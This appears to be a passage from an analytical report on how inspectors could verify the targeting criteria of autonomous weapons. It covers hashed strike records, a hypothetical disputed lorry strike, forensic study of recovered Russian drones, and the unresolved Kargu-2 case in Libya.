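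A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the record since the box stored the hash, but the record could already have been false by then if the host had fed the console a false video. A host could also store hashes of several versions of the same attack and later reveal the version that looks most compliant. To prevent this, the box should accept only one record per shot and number its entries.

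### A record for the tank-hunter

No operator selects the tank-hunter's target, so a video of somebody's hands would prove little. Its record would have to show which targeting criteria the munition applied:

| Item in the record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the program and weights, taken as the munition arms itself | Whether it ran the reviewed build |
| The mission data | Which threshold, area and time limit applied |
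| Camera pictures from the last few seconds | What was in view |
| The score of every object in those pictures | Why it attacked one object and ignored the others |
| Position, likely position error and time | Whether the attack was within the limits |
| Operator actions | Who loaded the mission data, chose the mode and launched the munition, and whether anyone tried to cancel |

If the whole record has a single hash, the state would have to reveal all of it to prove any part. Engineers can avoid this by adding a random number to each item, hashing each item separately, and then hashing the list of hashes. The state could then reveal the threshold and keep the scores secret.

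The tank-hunter destroys itself when it attacks, along with any recorder on board. The launcher can keep the mission data, the operator actions and the build hashes taken at launch, but the pictures and scores are created in flight, so the munition would have to transmit them before impact. If a compressed picture takes 100 kilobytes, sending all ten pictures a second requires a link of 8 megabits per second. Sending only the picture that led to the attack would take 0.8 seconds at 1 megabit per second. The 32-byte hash would be much easier to send, but it is useless if the record it is meant to verify is destroyed.

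Jamming could stop the munition from sending even a single picture. The state could program the munition not to attack until the launcher confirms that it has received the record, but then an enemy could disable the weapon with a jammer, and few armies would accept that. The munition could instead store the record in a hardened memory that survives the explosion. This memory would usually land on the enemy's side, so the state would encrypt it to keep the enemy from reading it. The state couldn't alter the record while the enemy held it, and an inquiry could read it if the state supplied the key.

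A record is more useful if it refers to a registered version. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as part of the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a system of registers and machine-readable legal instructions for AI agents. A defence ministry would register each autonomous system with the state of its model and tie the weapons review to that state. Later checks would look for changes, and the system could lose its authority to act if a change was unauthorised. For each decision that the instructions govern, the system would record the version of the instructions in force, whether they permitted the act, and a hash of the input.

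AULA would mainly help a state's own auditors, because each state would use its own register. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and have not yet tested the architecture empirically. Their worked example is a search-and-rescue drone that sends its records when it regains contact, but the tank-hunter may never regain contact.

### A disputed strike on a lorry

Suppose a tank-hunter destroys a lorry at 14:07 and kills the driver. The enemy says the lorry was carrying vegetables and the host has been lowering its thresholds. The host says its munitions apply only the reviewed criteria. The record reached the launcher, and inspectors have collected the record's hash.

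The inquiry checks the record against the hash, and they match. The program and weights are those of the reviewed build. However, the mission data contains a threshold of 0.70, and the lorry's recorded score is 0.78. The inquiry gives the same picture to the munition that both sides sealed at the review, and that munition also scores the lorry at 0.78. At the approved threshold of 0.90, the weapon would have ignored the lorry, so the lower threshold explains the attack. The operator entries show who loaded the mission data.

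The same check could have led to other conclusions:

| Weights in the record | Threshold | Recorded score | Score from the sealed munition | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 | The munition applied the approved criteria, and the detector made a mistake |
| Not reviewed | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.78 | Somebody had installed another detector, and the reviewed one would have ignored the lorry |
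| Reviewed | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.78 | The record is false, or the munition ran a different detector from the one it measured |

If the approved detector made the mistake, the inquiry would also need to know how many civilian vehicles the munitions scanned but did not attack, so that it could judge whether the error rate was within the specification.

The objects that the munition ignored can also help if the inquiry distrusts the mission data. An attack on an object that scored 0.93 fits any threshold up to 0.93, including 0.70. But suppose the munition had earlier passed over another lorry that scored 0.84, inside the permitted area and within the time limit. The threshold must then have been above 0.84. In general, if no other rule prevented an attack,

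highest score ignored < *τ* ≤ lowest score attacked

A record of the attacked object alone gives only the upper limit.

Each strike also tests the criteria in only one situation. The strike at 14:07 shows how one munition treated one lorry in one light, but not how it would treat an excavator or how another brigade's munitions would behave. Disputed strikes are also an unrepresentative sample, because an inquiry is more likely to hear of a lorry destroyed in a village than of one destroyed on an empty road. If the repository covered every launch, inspectors could open randomly chosen records as well as those of disputed strikes. The sample sizes would be the same as for checking munitions.

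The host still holds the records and can say that jamming destroyed a missing one. Inspectors can at least count the remaining munitions, so if a depot received 40 and has 28 left, the host has to account for 12, through launch entries or otherwise. The two sides would have to agree in advance what to conclude from a missing record. Counting it against the host gives an enemy a reason to jam the transmission, but excusing it gives a host with something to hide a reason to lose the record.

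### What investigators can learn from wreckage

Munitions also miss, run out of power or get shot down, and the other side may then recover the hardware without asking the host. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) argues that arms control for autonomous weapons should rely more on evidence from recovered hardware. Ukraine and Russia have each fielded more than a million drones and lose them in huge numbers. Recovered drones may contain flight logs, altitude data, images and video, and investigators can trace their parts to suppliers.

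Kallenborn looks for signs that a drone could have acted alone. He considers the lack of any means of receiving commands strong evidence of this. An AI chip is not conclusive, because a person may still choose the targets of a drone that has one. He treats the absence of one as strong evidence against autonomy, but this overstates the case for small drones, which may not need one, as Mittelsteadt acknowledged.

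Analysts have drawn different conclusions from Ukrainian teardowns of Russian weapons. Several of the weapons contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer that Nvidia sells for robotics and computer vision. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026) reported one such find and said only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI. The Institute for Science and International Security went further, concluding that the Jetson module in the Lancet-3 lets the drone seek and track specific objects autonomously.

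The V2U, a Russian attack drone, has the same module. Ukrainian intelligence says the drone can search for and select targets itself (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). But UNITED24 Media reports that an operator can also fly it manually through a Ukrainian mobile network, so the parts alone don't show whether the drone or an operator chose the target in a particular attack. Calibre Defence thinks a well-trained V2U could recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers, which look distinctive, but would struggle with the civilian vehicles that both armies use for transport.

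Investigators can learn much more from a drone's software than from its chips. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation, operators had directed it to a specific petrol station, and its software chose the target in the final stretch of flight. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded before reaching its target, so investigators could not have determined from the damage alone what it was targeting.

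Researchers also told the newspaper that they had found unencrypted data on a recovered Jetson module, including pictures of the terrain and code listing the categories of object that the system had learned to recognise and attack. This is a rare case of outsiders reading part of a fielded weapon's targeting criteria. However, a list of categories doesn't include the threshold or show how often the detector mistakes one category for another. If the weights also survived, investigators could measure these errors without the host's help by running the weights on thousands of pictures.

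Investigators who recovered a weapon's weights would still need to know what the legal reviewers had approved. If the state that fielded the weapon had deposited a hash of the reviewed weights, investigators could compare it with a hash of the recovered ones. A match would be convincing evidence that the weapon carried the reviewed weights, but a mismatch would be less conclusive because the enemy usually recovers the weapon and could have altered the files.

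Investigators may recover nothing from better-protected weapons. Kallenborn warns that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and that investigators lack the reference copies of software that they have for common commercial models. *Who Watches the New Watchmen?* (2021) found that most research on drone forensics covers popular commercial models, and that even for these, a manufacturer's next product may make a technique obsolete.

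### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known accusation that a weapon chose its own targets remains unresolved. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated from Tripoli in 2020. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. The Panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

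This wording does not specify which weapon hit whom. The journalist James Vincent points out that the Panel did not say outright that an autonomous attack had killed anyone (his article is reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study in the ICRC's online casebook). It was also unclear whether the drones had been out of contact with their operators when they attacked. Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". Howitzers and long-range missiles were also used in the battle, which made it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

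The Panel gave a single list of sources for this part of the report, including confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, published analyses and social media, so readers can't tell which of them supports the claim about programming. The Panel could establish more about the hardware, identifying the transfer of the Kargu-2 to Libya on 27 May 2020 and holding Türkiye responsible, but that doesn't show which mode the crews used.

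Ismail Demir, then head of Türkiye's defence procurement agency, denied the account, saying that issuing the final order "works very clearly" in the Turkish system (TurDef, *Demir Denies UN Report*). The chief executive of the manufacturer, STM, said that an operator has to press a button, according to the EurAsian Times. STM now advertises drones that share target data and carry out coordinated attacks autonomously, but this is weak evidence of what its drones did in 2020.

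Outsiders can't check the accusation or the denial. After a Patriot shot down a British Tornado, the British inquiry could work out which criteria the aircraft had met, but the Patriot belonged to an ally. In Libya, a sealed record of each attack could have shown whether an operator pressed the button. If no operator did, investigators would still need the mission data, because STM named both vehicles and people as possible targets and only that data would show which the crews had set the drones to attack.
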